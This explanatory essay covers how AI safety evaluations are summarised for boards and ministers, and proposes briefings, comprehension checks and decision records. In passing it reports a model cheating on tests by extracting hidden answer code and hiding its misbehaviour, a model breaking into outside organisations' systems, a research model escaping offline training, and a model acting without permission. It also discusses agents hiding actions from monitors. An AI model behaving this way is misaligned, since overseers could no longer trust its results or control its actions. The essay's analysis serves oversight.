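The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, uses fixed phrases to describe how likely its findings are. "Very likely" means a probability of over 90%, and "virtually certain" means over 99%. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked people in 24 countries, in 17 languages, what probability they thought sentences from the panel's reports conveyed. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that there were 10,000 participants and that only 27% interpreted the phrases as the panel intended.

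Most people's answers were too close to 50%. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%. People also overestimated the chance of events that the panel called unlikely. Putting the numerical range beside the phrase raised the share of correct interpretations to 40%. Fordham says it doubled the share for the most extreme phrases.

Numbers therefore helped, but about three in five people still gave the wrong answer even though the right one was in front of them. One of the researchers told reporters that people let their opinions colour their perceptions. Someone who doubts climate science may read "over 90%", understand it, and then answer with their own estimate. If so, the experiment partly measured disagreement, and anyone testing a director's understanding should ask separately what the report's writers believe and what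 the director believes.

Safety reports mostly deal with low probabilities, where a vague phrase can hide much larger relative differences. "Very unlikely" could describe a chance of 1 in 20 or 1 in 10,000, a 500-fold difference that would justify very different safeguards. Budescu (2016) recommended letting IPCC authors give a narrower range than the standard one when the data allow it, such as "Likely (65%–75%)". AI developers will often lack the data for a narrow range, but they can still give a wide one and say that it rests on judgement.

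The wording of a probability can also affect how readers interpret it. The IPCC recommends calling an improbable outcome "unlikely" instead of saying it has "a small probability". Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) argue against negative terms like "unlikely" in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*. Both phrases can describe a 10% chance, but "unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening, which could make a risk in a safety report easier to dismiss.

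### The size of an effect

Even a precise number may influence a decision very little. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, surveyed 191 mostly high-ranking US federal employees whose work involved evidence about government programmes. Each official read about six hypothetical programmes and chose the highest cost at which they would fund each one, with options ranging from under $1,000 to $1 billion.

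Toma and Bell randomly varied three details in the programme descriptions: the number of people reached, how long the effects lasted, and whether the programme changed the outcome that ultimately mattered or only an earlier step, such as clicks on an advertisement. Some officials saw a version with 10, 100 or 1,000 times the impact of the same programme's weakest version.

An official who valued programmes in proportion to their impact would have an elasticity of 1, so ten times the impact would be worth ten times the money. The officials' elasticity was 0.33. In Toma and Bell's model, value is proportional to impact raised to the power of 0.33, so doubling the impact adds about 26% to the valuation. Toma and Bell give the increase as 33%, but that shorthand is accurate only for small changes.

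They also tested two displays. One showed two versions of the same programme side by side. The other converted each possible cost into an annual cost per person helped, a figure officials could have worked out from the description. The table applies the elasticities they found to larger differences in impact.

| Display | Elasticity | Increase in valuation for 10 times the impact | For 100 times | For 1,000 times |
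|---|---|---|---|---|
| One programme at a time | 0.33 | 2.1 times | 4.6 times | 9.8 times |
| Cost per person added | 0.53 | 3.4 times | 11 times | 39 times |
| Two versions side by side | 0.59 | 3.9 times | 15 times | 59 times |
| Valuation in proportion to impact | 1 | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |

Officials paid particularly little attention to the number of people a programme reached. *Understanding and Improving How Policymakers Respond to Program Impact*, a summary by the US government's Office of Evaluation Sciences, which ran the survey, gives an elasticity of 0.24 for that number and 0.58 for how long the effects lasted. If officials respond to harms in the same way, they may treat an accident that could kill 5,000 people as not much worse than one that could kill 500.

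Officials may have had good reasons for some of this, since a new programme can have political value whatever its size. Toma and Bell reply that if preferences explained everything, displays that added no information about impact would not have changed the answers. This is convincing for the cost-per-person display. The side-by-side result is a little harder to interpret, because showing two nearly identical programmes on one screen encourages respondents to give them different values.

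Only 13% of the 1,469 people invited completed the survey, which asked them to value benefits rather than judge risks. Officials interested in evidence were probably more likely to reply, so typical officials may be less sensitive than these figures suggest. A sample of 500 members of the public had an elasticity of only 0.21.

It is unclear whether experience helps. The 2022 draft found that officials with more experience of such decisions were more sensitive to impact, but the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* reports no correlation with self-reported experience of evaluation. So a company shouldn't assume that an experienced board will respond properly to the size of a risk.

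A developer could adapt both displays for a safety report. If a safeguard failed in 0.1% of tests on the previous model and 0.01% on the new one, the report could show the two rates side by side and add that they equal 1,000 and 100 failures per million attempts. Nobody seems to have tested whether this helps readers of AI safety reports.

### The Columbia slide

Readers can also misjudge a risk because of where the key fact appears. In January 2003, a piece of foam insulation struck the space shuttle Columbia's wing during launch. While the crew were in orbit, engineers used slides from Boeing to brief NASA staff on the possible damage. The shuttle broke up on its return, and all seven astronauts died.

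The Columbia Accident Investigation Board published Edward Tufte's analysis of one of the slides, which was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". A hurried manager could easily have taken this title to mean that the engineers had probably overestimated the damage. Tufte, a Yale specialist in presenting information, pointed out that "conservatism" referred to the choice of test models, not to the predicted damage.

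The slide arranged 11 simple sentences in six levels of importance. The last line gave the volume of the foam that hit Columbia as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches for the test pieces. This made it 640 times larger than anything the engineers had used to calibrate their model, though later analysis reduced the figure to 400. Tufte suggested "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" as a better title.

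He also counted five uses of "significant" or "significantly" on the slide. One described an effect that was merely detectable in a test, and another described damage that could kill everyone on board. Someone could have read every line and still not known which kind of damage the engineers expected.

It is hard to know how much the slide contributed to the disaster. Tufte analysed it after the accident, when everyone knew which line mattered, and nobody tested a clearer version on NASA's managers. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also found that staff had cut a 40-minute damage briefing to a three-minute discussion for the mission's management team. The team's leader was hurrying to conclude that there was no safety problem, so a better title might not have slowed her down.

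NASA's managers also refused the engineers' request for images of the shuttle, a mistake that better slides could not have fixed. The engineers then had to prove there was a danger without the evidence they needed. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board said this reversed the proper burden of proof, because operators of dangerous systems should have to show that those systems are safe. A commentary on the American news site Today called it a delusion to assume that a critical system is safe just because nothing indicates otherwise.

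Readers can make the same mistake with AI test results. Suppose testers try 100 times to get dangerous instructions from a model and fail every time. If the true success rate were 3%, there would be about a 5% chance of 100 failures in a row (0.97 to the power of 100). The result is therefore good evidence against a success rate much above 3%, but a 3% rate would still produce 30,000 dangerous answers in a million attempts by the public. This calculation also assumes that the testers were as skilled and persistent as the people who would misuse the model.

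### One test with three results

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that a board could misread in several ways. It used a measure called the 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time people would need for tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate. A director new to the term could easily mistake a ten-hour horizon for how long a model can run.

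METR caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one software task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | What a director might conclude from this figure alone |
|---|---|---|---|
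| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model is no more capable than some already on the market, so existing safeguards will do |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The model can do nearly two weeks of skilled work, so the company should add safeguards before release |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given | The model can do nearly seven weeks of skilled work, so the company should stop the release |

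Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts 11.3 hours roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

None of these conclusions would be justified, because METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. Scoring cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Scoring it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving those attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work.

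Confidence intervals could make the misunderstanding worse. The interval for the lowest estimate, 5 to 40 hours, includes neither of the other two estimates. It is calculated by counting cheating as failure, so it leaves out the uncertainty about whether cheating should count that way. A careful director who checked the interval could therefore become more confident in a figure that METR did not trust.

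METR instead used benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research, or that it met the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. A director would miss this conclusion by stopping at "not robust", and might not realise how little it depended on the time horizon after reading only the conclusion.

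OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes the stronger claim that Sol does not reach even the lower High threshold. METR's evaluation addressed only the Critical threshold, so a briefing that said METR had "confirmed OpenAI's assessment" would be wrong.

Reports of misbehaviour are also easy to misread. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported cheating and concealment, because the company would probably detect more dangerous tendencies too. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. Before treating a fall in reported misbehaviour as good news, a board would need to ask whether the monitoring could still catch it.

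### What evaluation reports leave out

METR told readers how it had scored the cheating, what access it had to the model, and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. It said that review had not changed its conclusions, but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Many reports omit this sort of information.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI models, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside organisations. The researchers scored each report from 0 to 2 on nine kinds of information. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators had tested, but only 0.35 on the evaluators' access and resources and 0.15 on matters such as how evaluators were chosen and paid.

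Only seven of the 20 reports specified resources such as access to the model, computing power or time. These resources can affect what a result means, because a model that refuses a dangerous request with its safeguards on may comply with them off. None of the reports explicitly said what would make its findings out of date, such as further training. Eighteen acknowledged limitations, but ten did so only minimally. A director could read all of such a report and still not know how far to trust its results.

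Staufer and colleagues measured how thoroughly the reports described the work, not how good the work was. A report that explained why it had no outside review could get full marks for that item. The scale was also coarse, and later reports may be better. Their proposed remedy, a checklist called an audit card, would take evaluators extra time to complete, and readers would still have trouble verifying what it disclosed.

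In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the extra paperwork by collecting published information automatically. Their online tool covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability. It shows whether others have enough information to repeat a test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether the result can be compared with others. A summary mode for officials puts these findings into plain sentences, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

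Most published results would trigger at least one of the tool's warnings. For 96.5% of the combinations of model and measure, the public record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold.

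The tool has several limits, most of which Reuel and colleagues acknowledge. It shows whether information is present, not whether the test was rigorous, and its 5% threshold ignores chance variation between samples. It relies on organisations to describe their own relationship to the developer. It also covers test scores, whereas a safety report's most important claim may be an argument, for example that monitoring would catch a model that sabotaged its developer's work.

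The people Reuel and colleagues interviewed generally liked the tool, and one said it saved a huge amount of time. Systematic usability testing was planned but had not yet been done. There is no evidence yet that officials who use the summary mode understand the results better than those who read the original report.

### A short comprehension check

A board or agency could test understanding more directly by asking each reader four questions. The table gives answers that someone who has read the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol might give.

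| Question | A good answer | An answer that suggests a misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|
| What is the main risk, and how serious do the writers think it is? | Catastrophic loss of control. They think the model's limited abilities make this less likely for now | "It cheats in exams" |
| What is the strongest evidence against their conclusion? | One way of scoring the test gave over 270 hours, and the model tried to hide misbehaviour | "There isn't any, because it scored 11.3 hours" |
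| What did they not test? | They focused on ability, not alignment, and could not establish whether a model had learned to evade monitoring | "Nothing important, because they had full access" |
| What result would change your decision? | A score far above other models on long tasks where cheating was impossible | "Any bad result" |

Nobody has validated this proposed check. The right answer to the last question depends on the decision and on how much risk the reader will accept. In a good answer, the reader names a result that someone could obtain and says what they would then do differently.

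Readers should answer questions about the report in writing, without consulting it or using an AI tool, before they discuss it with one another. Ten minutes would probably be enough. Someone who knows the evidence should write down acceptable answers beforehand, preferably an outside evaluator rather than the executive who wants the release approved. The chair can arrange a briefing for a director who gets a question wrong, but if most directors get the same question wrong, the report probably needs rewriting.

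Researchers could validate the check by randomly giving officials either a clear or a confusing version of the same report. Officials with the clear version should score higher. The researchers could then present a new test result that undermines the report's conclusion and see whether high scorers are more likely than low scorers to change their decision. If they aren't, the check may mostly be measuring memory.

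## Writing a briefing that gets read

People who want to make a safety report clearer will usually write a page or two for directors to read first, rather than rewrite the whole document. Some directors will read only those pages.

Advice on writing a briefing that gets read is easier to find than evidence. Pantelides's guidance for company secretaries combines survey results with opinions from roundtables and members' emails. The table separates the two.

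| Advice | Support for it |
|---|---|
| Tell the author what the board needs and why | 49% rate their packs good or excellent where authors get a clear brief, and 14% where they don't |
| Use a template | 50% of organisations with templates rate their packs weak or poor, and 84% of those without |
| Give authors structured feedback | 48% of packs rated weak or poor with feedback, and 81% without |
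| State what the board must do | Practitioners' judgement |
| Pose three to five questions and put a short answer directly under each | Practitioners' judgement |
| Keep the executive summary to one page | Practitioners' judgement |
| Limit the length of papers | Practitioners' judgement, with a warning that rigid limits can exclude necessary detail |

The differences in the first three rows are large, but they are only correlations. A company that briefs its authors well probably also has a capable company secretary and a chair who complains about bad papers. Respondents rated their packs, so we can't tell from the figures whether directors opened more papers, changed their beliefs or made different decisions. Bad prose doesn't seem to be the main problem, since 75% in the same research said papers were easy to read and make sense of, but only 45% said the pack helped the board have focused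 conversations.

A randomised trial of briefing layouts would have to measure separately whether recipients open a briefing, whether it changes their beliefs and whether they act on it. Toma and Bell tested displays that changed how much officials said they would pay for a programme, which is closer to a change in belief than to action. The officials had also agreed to take part, so the result doesn't show whether a busy person would open the document.

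A trial of opening rates would also need far more people than any board has. If 50% of recipients opened the ordinary version and 60% opened the new one, researchers would need about 385 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. No developer or regulator appears to have run such a trial with safety reports, so anyone designing a safety briefing has to rely mostly on judgement.

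### Two system cards and a changed rating

Much can depend on a summary's wording. In the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, Anthropic wrote that its assessment "remains" that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. Two months earlier, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, it had rated the risk "very low".

"Remains" is accurate, because Anthropic had already changed the rating in its August risk report. But a minister who last read about Claude in July would take the word to mean nothing had changed. Anthropic explained the change in the 1 September card for two other models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, where it said it rated the risk low rather than very low because of greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. These probably include the one in which a Claude model got into the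 systems of three outside organisations.

Opus 5.5 did not cause the higher rating. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had the best scores to date on the company's automated test of behaviour. A briefing headed "New Claude model more dangerous than the last" would correctly suggest that the rating rose but wrongly blame the model.

The cards also cover two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts whose skills are the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind. Anthropic treats both Opus models as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

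The word "treats" matters here because Anthropic, in the body of the Opus 5 card, calls this a conservative choice and admits that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1. A briefing that said the model had "reached" CB-1 would present a precaution as a finding. The writer should also check that "not CB-2" meant the same thing both times, because Anthropic's August report lists an updated threshold for new weapons among the changes since the previous risk report.

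### The briefing

The briefing below is for an invented minister in a country with its own AI safety institute. The facts about Claude are real, but the deadline, the costs and the government's options are made up.

> **To the Minister for Technology, from the AI policy unit, 25 September 2026**
>
> **What do we need from you?** Please decide by 9 October whether we should ask Anthropic for the evidence behind its higher rating of AI risk. We recommend asking.
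>
> **What has happened?** Anthropic now rates the risk that its AI will cause a catastrophe by acting on unintended goals as "low". In July it said "very low". It is less certain than it was because of incidents during cybersecurity tests. Its newest model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not cause the change.
>
> **What else is new since July?** Opus 5.5 has stronger safeguards against biological misuse than Opus 5. Anthropic's verdicts on weapons are the same for both. As a precaution, it treats them as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It does not think they can replace the rare experts who could develop new ones.
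>
> **What is the evidence?** In simulated tests, Opus 5.5 tried to get round its limits about 85% less often than Opus 5. On the other side, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in one comparison, which left out the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products.
>
> **How sure is Anthropic?** "Low" is a judgement, and the card's summary gives no probability for it. Opus 5.5 often seems to suspect that it is being tested, so it may behave differently in real use.
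>
> **Who disagrees?** The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejected Anthropic's reasons for thinking that Opus 5 could not replace weapons experts. He argued that a competent user could fix the failures it cited. Anthropic gives similar reasons for Opus 5.5, but he was writing before its release.
>
> **What are the options?**
>
> 1. Wait for Anthropic's next risk report, due between November and February. This costs nothing, but we would learn little before then.
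> 2. Ask Anthropic which incidents changed the rating, what it has fixed and what would change the rating again. This would take two days of staff time. We cannot compel an answer. (Recommended)
> 3. Ask our AI safety institute to test the model. This would take three months and delay its other work.
>
> **Where is the detail?** In Anthropic's August risk report, see page 71 for the overall rating, pages 67 to 69 for its limitations and page 14 for the weapons threshold. The official who wrote this briefing has read those pages and both system cards, and can see you on Tuesday at 10.
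>
> **Your decision:** Option ___ Reason: ______ Signed and dated: ______

The briefing is a little over 400 words, so it fits on two pages with space for notes. The test result and the warning about suspicion of testing come from *Anthropic lança Claude Opus 5.5, com desempenho do Fable 5.1* (2026), an article about the announcement in the Brazilian business magazine Exame. The refusal result comes from the Opus 5.5 card.

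### The decision, the answer and the change

A system card contains no request for a decision, so the person writing a briefing from one has to specify what decision is needed. Pantelides recommends making the request explicit at the end of the summary, under a heading such as "Input sought", but a safety briefing should probably open with it. A minister may not read to the end, and if she knows from the start that she must choose between waiting and writing to Anthropic, she can read the rest with that choice in mind.

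Choosing the question also gives the writer a lot of power over the decision. If the writer had asked the minister only to "note" the new rating, she would probably have noted it. If the question had been whether to ban the model, a letter to Anthropic might have seemed timid. Agreeing the question with the minister's office before drafting reduces the risk that the writer steers the decision. If there is no decision to make, the writer should say so, because a minister who keeps getting artificial requests will give less attention to a real one.

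The answer comes next, so that a reader who stops after the second paragraph still knows the main finding. Pantelides suggests that templates replace "Background" with a heading such as "What do we propose to do and why?", because authors can put anything under a vague heading. However, a reader who already has the answer may treat the evidence as a formality. A short answer can also sound too certain. In the invented briefing, "The risk is low" would have made a shorter second paragraph, but it would have left out the change and Anthropic's growing uncertainty.

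Leading with what has changed saves the most time for someone who sees a report on every new model. It also helps explain why the paper is coming to the board now, which Pantelides wants every summary to cover. But readers also need to know the level of risk, because a minister who read only that Anthropic had "raised its risk rating" might imagine something much worse than a move from very low to low.

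Comparing each report only with the last one can also hide a slow increase. If five models in a row are each 15% riskier than the one before, every briefing could truthfully report a small change, but the risk would have doubled (1.15^5 ≈ 2.01). Anthropic often assesses a model by comparing it with an earlier one. According to *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong post, the company issued no new risk report for Opus 4.8 because the model did not advance beyond an earlier one, Mythos Preview. A writer can guard against this by adding a comparison with a fixed date, such as the same month a year earlier.

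### The evidence, the uncertainty and the dissent

A two-page briefing has room for only a few results, so the writer can make a model look dangerous or harmless without saying anything false. The Opus 5 card has results that could support either impression. On a test of practical virology, the model scored 0.59, while human experts averaged 0.221. A minister who saw only that result might conclude that the model could replace the experts.

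The same card describes a trial in which models had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and carry out a project to design 30 proteins that would bind to one protein but not to a near-identical one. Claude Mythos 5, a stronger model, delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 had two attempts. In one it produced 17 unranked designs after dropping part of the goal, and in the other it delivered nothing and went silent for the last eight hours. A minister who saw only this trial might conclude that Opus 5 was very bad at biology.

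Anthropic relied partly on the trial in judging that Opus 5 did not cross CB-2. The trial consisted of only two attempts, and the company notes that it has not run such experiments at scale. It also limited its weapons evaluations of Opus 5 to automated tests, reasoning that Mythos 5 was stronger anyway. The evaluations included no expert red-teaming (attempts by specialists to draw out dangerous help) and no trials of how much the model helps people. The fairest short account would give the virology score, the failed trial and the lack of tests with people in three sentences.

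Pantelides advises authors to say how confident they are and where that confidence comes from. Many writers instead add a stock sentence, such as "AI evaluation is a developing science", which would be equally true of a safe model and a dangerous one. Listing every caveat doesn't work much better, because readers can't tell which ones matter. Anthropic's August report sets out its limitations on misalignment under four headings, one of which is that models might be better at acting covertly than the company believes. The invented briefing mentions only the model's suspicion that it is being tested, because that directly affects how far the good test results can be trusted.

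The inquiry into Britain's pandemic planning showed why ministers should hear about disagreement among experts. But a briefing can easily exaggerate a dissent. The LessWrong post argues that the Opus 4.8 card's "reassurance outruns the evidence" in some places, but adds that none of these concerns shows on its own that the model is unsafe. A briefing that said "Critics say Claude is unsafe" would misrepresent the post.

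In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz says that no smart user would let the model waste eight hours of an expensive study without trying to fix the problem, so he doubts that the failed trial shows how much a determined person could get out of the model. He also complains that the tests of autonomy are saturated, meaning that models now score too highly for the tests to tell them apart.

A minister might reasonably ask why a briefing gives one blogger as much space as a company's safety team. The best reason is that the blogger identified a specific assumption she can ask about. A briefing should name the dissenter, the exact claim in dispute and the reason for disputing it. If there is time, the writer should also send the dissenter the sentence describing the objection and ask whether it is fair.

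### The options and the full document

When a board has to make a decision, Pantelides wants the paper to give the options with their benefits, risks and costs. This helps directors who are not specialists, because comparing a letter with a three-month test is easier than judging a safety argument from scratch. But an official who wants a particular outcome can list it with two absurd alternatives. A list of "do nothing", "write to Anthropic" and "ban all AI" contains only one serious option. Writers can check whether a sensible person would defend each option. Waiting should usually be on the list, with its drawbacks stated as honestly as those of the other options.

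A briefing should refer readers to specific pages of the full report. A reader told to "see page 71" has one page to read instead of 186. Page references also discourage the writer from overstating a finding, because anyone can check it in a minute. They become less reliable if developers revise the report after publishing it, so the briefing should also give the report's version and date.

Pantelides suggests a "rocket ship" structure for papers that go to several groups, with a front section that the board can read on its own and a back section for a committee. She warns that strict page limits can push authors to move everything into appendices. The pack would then get longer despite its shorter front section, and a director might have to search an appendix for the one fact that mattered.

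### The case against shortening

Every summary leaves something out, and whoever chooses what to leave out gains influence over the decision. Two summaries of the Iraq estimate omitted its dissents, and ordinary executive summaries can leave out qualifications too. Mowshowitz quotes the Opus 5 card as rating alignment risk "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview", while the card's executive summary says only "very low".

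The three-page summary had room for the missing qualification, which is nine words long. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had called the risk very low "though higher than for previous Sonnet models" in the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5. There is no sign that anyone removed the Opus 5 qualification to mislead people, but a director who read only the Opus 5 summary would not have known that the risk had already risen once before August.

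Some people send directors everything. *Information overload* (2019), a report by the British accountancy body ICAEW based on interviews about boards in financial services, found that unfiltered information can reassure executives that they are "not hiding" anything. Some directors also prefer to choose for themselves what matters, and sending everything takes less work than writing something suited to the board. ICAEW still calls the practice unhelpful and dangerous, because directors lose sight of the big picture.

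Its evidence is practitioners' opinion, but a fact can certainly get lost in a very long pack. A determined director can still find it there, but has no way to find a fact that was left out. Shortening is therefore much safer when the reader also has the full report.

A report can be written in layers, with a one-paragraph answer, a two-page briefing, and a full document that the briefing cites by page. ICAEW's interviews support a similar structure, with summaries and key facts first and fuller information as needed. Layers also suit boards where one director wants every detail and another wants a single page. They fail if the writer sounds more certain in the shorter versions than in the full document, so the writer should check every probability, "may" and "probably" in the briefing against the original.

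A second person should check the summary too. Pantelides quotes a participant who tells company secretaries to review papers before they go into the board pack, because if the secretary can't follow something, the average non-executive "stands no chance". This is a good test of clarity, though it won't catch a summary that is clear but misleading unless the reviewer knows what the full report contains.

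The reviewer should list what a decision-maker needs from the full report before seeing the summary. A reviewer who saw the summary first might accept the author's choice of what mattered. The reviewer shouldn't report to the executive who wants the release approved, and should be able to add a sentence of disagreement that the author can't edit.

The August risk report and the Opus 5 card both contain a section headed as Claude's review of the assessment, so Anthropic already gets one kind of second opinion. An AI model can read hundreds of pages without getting tired and might well notice a missing caveat. But Claude is a questionable choice of independent reviewer for a document about whether Claude is safe. The LessWrong post raises a related concern about the Opus 4.8 card, that the models judging alignment are very similar to the one they assess.

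Readers should be able to talk to the people who did the tests. A director could ask an evaluator, without the executives present, "What would you have put on the first page?" The answer would show whether the summary had left out something the evaluator cared about. ICAEW notes that presentations by technical experts can slow meetings because directors start with different levels of knowledge. A confident speaker may also persuade the board of more than the results support. A half-hour call for the two or three directors with questions would probably be more useful than another presentation to everyone.

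### Summaries written by AI

AI tools make summaries so easy to produce that a safety finding may be summarised several times before it reaches a board. An evaluator could use an AI tool to shorten the results, an executive could use another to write the board paper, and a director could use a third to summarise the pack. Suppose each tool keeps 80% of the important caveats and drops the rest at random. Only about 51% would reach the director (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), although each summary would look fairly good beside its source.

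It is unclear how often this happens. Pantelides says unacknowledged use of AI is already widespread in board reporting, but she bases this on what people said at roundtables. In the survey, only 5% of governance professionals and directors were confident that their organisation used AI smartly in board reporting, while 46% said it did not. The survey measures opinion, and the guidance gives no rate of errors or omissions in AI summaries. Board Intelligence, her employer, sells AI tools for boards, which may help explain why the guidance warns that general-purpose tools are not always suitable.

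The guidance recommends using AI to draft executive summaries, particularly of long reports, because authors find it easier to improve a draft than to start one. This is risky for a safety report, because most of the judgement lies in deciding what goes on the first page, and an author who starts from a fluent draft may never ask what it left out. Pantelides does insist that a person review everything AI produces before it reaches the board, and that the executive presenting a paper remain accountable for it.

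The reviewer has to check the summary for both errors and omissions. They can catch errors by finding the page that supports each claim, but they need the list drawn up from the full report to catch omissions. People worried about AI inventing facts may check only for errors, and a summary without any can still leave out the most important finding.

Suppose a tool summarised the Opus 5.5 card's sentence on misalignment as "Anthropic's assessment remains that the risk is low". A reviewer checking for errors would find the sentence on page 2 and approve the summary. A reviewer who had first written "the rating was very low in July" on a list would see that the summary omitted the change. The tool could not have found the July rating in that sentence, so someone would have had to give it the earlier card and ask what had changed.

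Writers could use AI to check a briefing as well as, or instead of, drafting it. A participant in the guidance's roundtable said that AI is "quite good at identifying the gaps" if asked what a paper is missing. A writer could give a tool the full report, the previous report and the finished briefing, then ask it to list every caveat that had disappeared. Some items would be trivial and a few might be wrong, but the writer could check each one against the documents. The documents may be confidential, so the organisation needs to know where the tool stores them and whether its supplier can train models on them.

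## Following a warning through to a decision

The invented briefing on Claude ended with a line for the minister to choose an option, give a reason and sign. Her signature would count as action, but somebody would still have to write the letter to Anthropic, and somebody else would have to check that it solved the problem.

### The decision record

A company secretary or official can track a warning by opening a separate decision record for each finding that could change a decision. The table compares weak and useful entries for a hypothetical finding that AI agents can hide some of their actions from a company's monitoring.

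| Field | Weak entry | Useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Monitoring concerns | In 12 of 200 trials, an agent hid an action from the monitor (page 88) |
| Decision and reason | Noted | Fix this before the next training run, which will give agents more freedom |
| Owner | Security team | The head of infrastructure, who has the authority to delay the run |
| Deadline | As soon as possible | 14 March |
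| Test for closure | Patch installed | No hidden actions in 500 new trials, using tricks the owner has not seen |
| Checker | Head of infrastructure | An outside evaluator who reports to the board's risk committee |
| If the deadline passes | (blank) | The chief executive and the committee chair hear the next day, and the run does not start |

The owner and the checker should agree the test for closure before the work starts, because an owner who is running late will be tempted to propose an easier one. The test in the table is fairly demanding. Agents that could still hide an action in 0.6% of trials, down from 6%, would have only about a 5% chance of passing (0.994 to the power of 500).

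If the test for resolving a warning is weak, people can close the record while the danger remains. This could have happened with a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's source code had contained a fix for the root cause since February, but nobody released a new version at the time. Months later, OpenAI found that attackers could use the flaw to run their own code on other people's systems. Nobody knew in February that it was a security problem, so nobody was tracking it. If someone had been tracking it with the test "the code is correct", they would have closed the record while everyone using the released version still had the flaw.

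The checker also needs some independence from the company. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories to get more work. An expert panel advising the state suggested that officials might assign evaluations to auditors instead of letting companies hire their own. For a minor finding, a colleague from another team is probably good enough, since an outside check costs money and can take weeks.

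### Fixing the trigger in advance

A board can decide what to do about each finding as it comes up, or agree beforehand that a certain result will automatically trigger a certain action. The main argument for agreeing beforehand is that people commit before they know what they will have to give up. An executive who agrees in January to delay a release if a test fails doesn't yet know whether the failure will come the week before a big product launch.

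Triggers are also fast. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to train offline reached a public chatbot on the internet. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the company's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Staff may have sensibly used that time to check whether the alert was genuine, but an automatic stop would have ended the run at once and let them investigate afterwards.

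It would also stop some runs for no reason. Suppose that a needless stop costs $1 million, that stopping a real escape prevents $20 million of harm, and that *p* is the chance that an alert is genuine. Stopping automatically is worthwhile if

20*p* > 1 × (1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/21, which is about 4.8%.

On these invented figures, the company should stop the run even if 19 alerts in 20 are false. But the calculation leaves out how people react to false alarms. After 19 of them, someone may well make the alarm less sensitive.

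The argument for relying on judgement is that nobody can write a trigger for an event they haven't imagined. SB 53 has a fixed definition of a reportable incident, and Cal OES interpreted it as excluding the Hugging Face intrusion. A trigger also needs a measurement that people can trust. If a board had promised to delay any model with a time horizon above 50 hours, its decision on GPT-5.6 Sol would have depended on how the evaluators scored cheating, because METR's estimate was 11.3 hours under one scoring method and 71 under another.

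Judgement also lets people weigh one quality against another. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described such a trade-off in GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company had planned to release in October. The model was less likely than earlier ones to give up on hard tasks, but sometimes carried on without permission. Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users what it had done. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published where the bar was, so if the next model passes, outsiders won't be able to tell whether OpenAI improved the model or lowered the bar.

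California's proposed power to shut down dangerous models combines the two approaches. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials could order a halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. They would judge what counts as compelling, but the procedure after that would be fixed. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. Cal OES would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

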